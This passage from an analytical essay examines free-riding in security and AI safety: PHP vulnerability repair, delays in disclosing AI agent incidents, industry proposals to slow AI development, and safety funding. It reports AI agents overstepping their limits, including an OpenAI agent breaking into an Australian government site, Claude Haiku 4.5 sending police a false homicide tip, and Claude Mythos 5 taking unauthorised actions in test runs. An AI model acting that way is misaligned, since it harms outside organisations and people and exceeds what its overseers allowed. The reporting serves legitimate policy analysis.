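Those private reasons favour finding flaws over repairing them. AI has made finding flaws much cheaper, but repairing them still depends on a few people who know PHP's inner workings. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Another scan costs an AI company little, but it adds to the maintainers' work unless somebody also pays for maintainers.

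Free-riding explains only part of the delay. By 2024 the team had several possible repairs, and a single person with authority could have picked one. More money would have helped, but so would majority voting, which the team has since begun to introduce.

Cooperation also broke down near the end. Sharing a secret with more defenders brings in more help but also creates more ways for it to leak. The flaws' reference numbers began circulating online on 20 October, and the project brought the release forward by a day. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working against real targets. Some attackers may have known earlier, since InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out.

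In November, after the release, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which was caused by an incomplete PHP2Shell repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Website owners have to install every update themselves, and many run old versions of PHP that no longer get updates.

### Telling others about incidents

A company that finds its AI breaking into somebody else's system can warn the victim and help others prepare. Two incidents in 2026 show how long this can take, although neither did much harm.

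In June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached some non-public data but no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents that the government tabled in parliament, in Australian time:

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
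|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | by 12 August | up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the site | 10 September | at least 29 |
| The prime minister's office and national security officials know | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so much of the delay before 12 August was probably because it had not noticed the breach. How quickly a company notices still depends on how much it spends on monitoring. Faster monitoring costs the company money, while much of the benefit goes to the people its agents might harm.

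The next 29 days are harder to excuse, although OpenAI may have spent some of them checking the facts. It then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

The last nine days of the delay were within the Australian government, which had good reason to want the information quickly. Australia's security agencies had also failed to detect the break-in. Some of the delay was therefore bureaucratic slowness that would exist even without free-riding.

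Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Penalties may make companies more careful, but they also discourage companies from reporting incidents if reporting exposes them to prosecution. A penalty for late reporting would avoid this, provided someone could still discover hidden incidents.

Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted the tip through a police website on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October. The website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody had investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*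 (2026) quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable". It attributes the mistake to Claude's instructions, which banned logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia, almost the same as Anthropic's 81. Two cases are weak evidence, but both companies seem to have checked their agents' actions long afterwards rather than as they happened.

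After finding three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems during tests, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found no further cases as serious as the four known by then. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake, so one supplier's error can expose anyone who uses its tests.

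In August, the UK AI Security Institute published an incident from its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. Publishing the error let other testers avoid repeating it, though the institute somewhat damaged its own reputation by doing so.

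Companies have private reasons to publish too. A company that reports its own failures may win the trust of customers and regulators, and it controls how the story first appears. But it can get these benefits without revealing everything that other defenders could use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems and partly at their request. These omissions are reasonable, but they make the report less useful to anyone with the same weaknesses.

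Governments have begun to discuss sharing such information with each other. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Keeping a channel open takes almost no effort, but its value depends on what each government is willing to tell a rival. Disclosure can be slow even to a friendly government, as when a US company took almost three months to tell one about a minor breach.

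### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

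In November Amodei set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A company could adopt most of these measures without a law. Asking for one makes sense if each company is willing to wait only if its competitors wait too. This fits the models in which rivalry, more than indifference to the danger, keeps labs from slowing down. But a chief executive gives up little by supporting a rule until it takes effect, so the statements are weak evidence of what the companies would sacrifice.

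David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The objection has some force, because an evaluation that costs every developer the same amount burdens small developers much more. Leading companies could present a rule that protects their market share as a contribution to everyone's safety. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply first to whoever had the strongest model. The waiting period could still protect the leader if competitors had to wait just as long when they caught up. A proposal can both improve safety and protect leading companies, and lawmakers could reduce the conflict by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier.

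The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes another way to share the burden. As Gan describes it, the proposal would require each lab to devote at least a set share of its computing power to safety research that outsiders can inspect. A common percentage would take more computing power from larger labs and change the labs' relative positions less than if one lab acted alone. But labs could relabel work they already planned to do, as NATO governments can to meet their spending targets. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they can't easily tell safety research from capability research.

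It also matters where a lab gets the extra computing power. In Gan's model, taking it from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, and customers lose about two months of their usual services in total. The lab would give up revenue, but its capability research would continue at full speed, so it wouldn't fall behind its rivals. Taking the computing power from capability research would slow the lab down in the race. Competition therefore makes it easier for a lab to accept taking the power from customers, although the difference may be small for a lab that needs the revenue to buy more chips.

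### Why contributions are low

Free-riding donors would cut back when others give more, but the funding figures don't show this. Coefficient Giving expects to more than double its grants in 2026, and the other funders together still expect to give about five times as much as they did in 2025. However, donors may all be responding to the same events, such as rising AI fortunes and more visible dangers, which could hide some free-riding, as joint offensives did in the Congo study. The unpaid use of PHP is a clearer example of free-riding, because its users would benefit from better maintenance whatever they thought about misaligned AI.

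Competition helps explain why companies ask for rules that bind everyone. It is less relevant to PHP, where rival companies helped fix the same software and none put itself at a disadvantage by doing so.

Secrecy makes the total contribution to common defence look smaller than it is. Safety research and the protection of model weights could be among the largest contributions, but outsiders cannot quantify either. Secrecy also makes free-riding easier to hide, because nobody can criticise a company for cutting a budget it never published. Some secrecy is necessary, because details of a company's defences would help an attacker.

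People who disagree only about the size of the risk could justify very different budgets. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, somebody who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should spend nothing, and wouldn't be free-riding by doing so.

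A shortage of good ways to spend money may be the hardest explanation to rule out. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in Jones's baseline, the best level of spending would also be zero. But some useful work is clearly underfunded. Funding more PHP maintainers or faster monitoring of AI agents requires no scientific breakthrough and would benefit many people who don't contribute.
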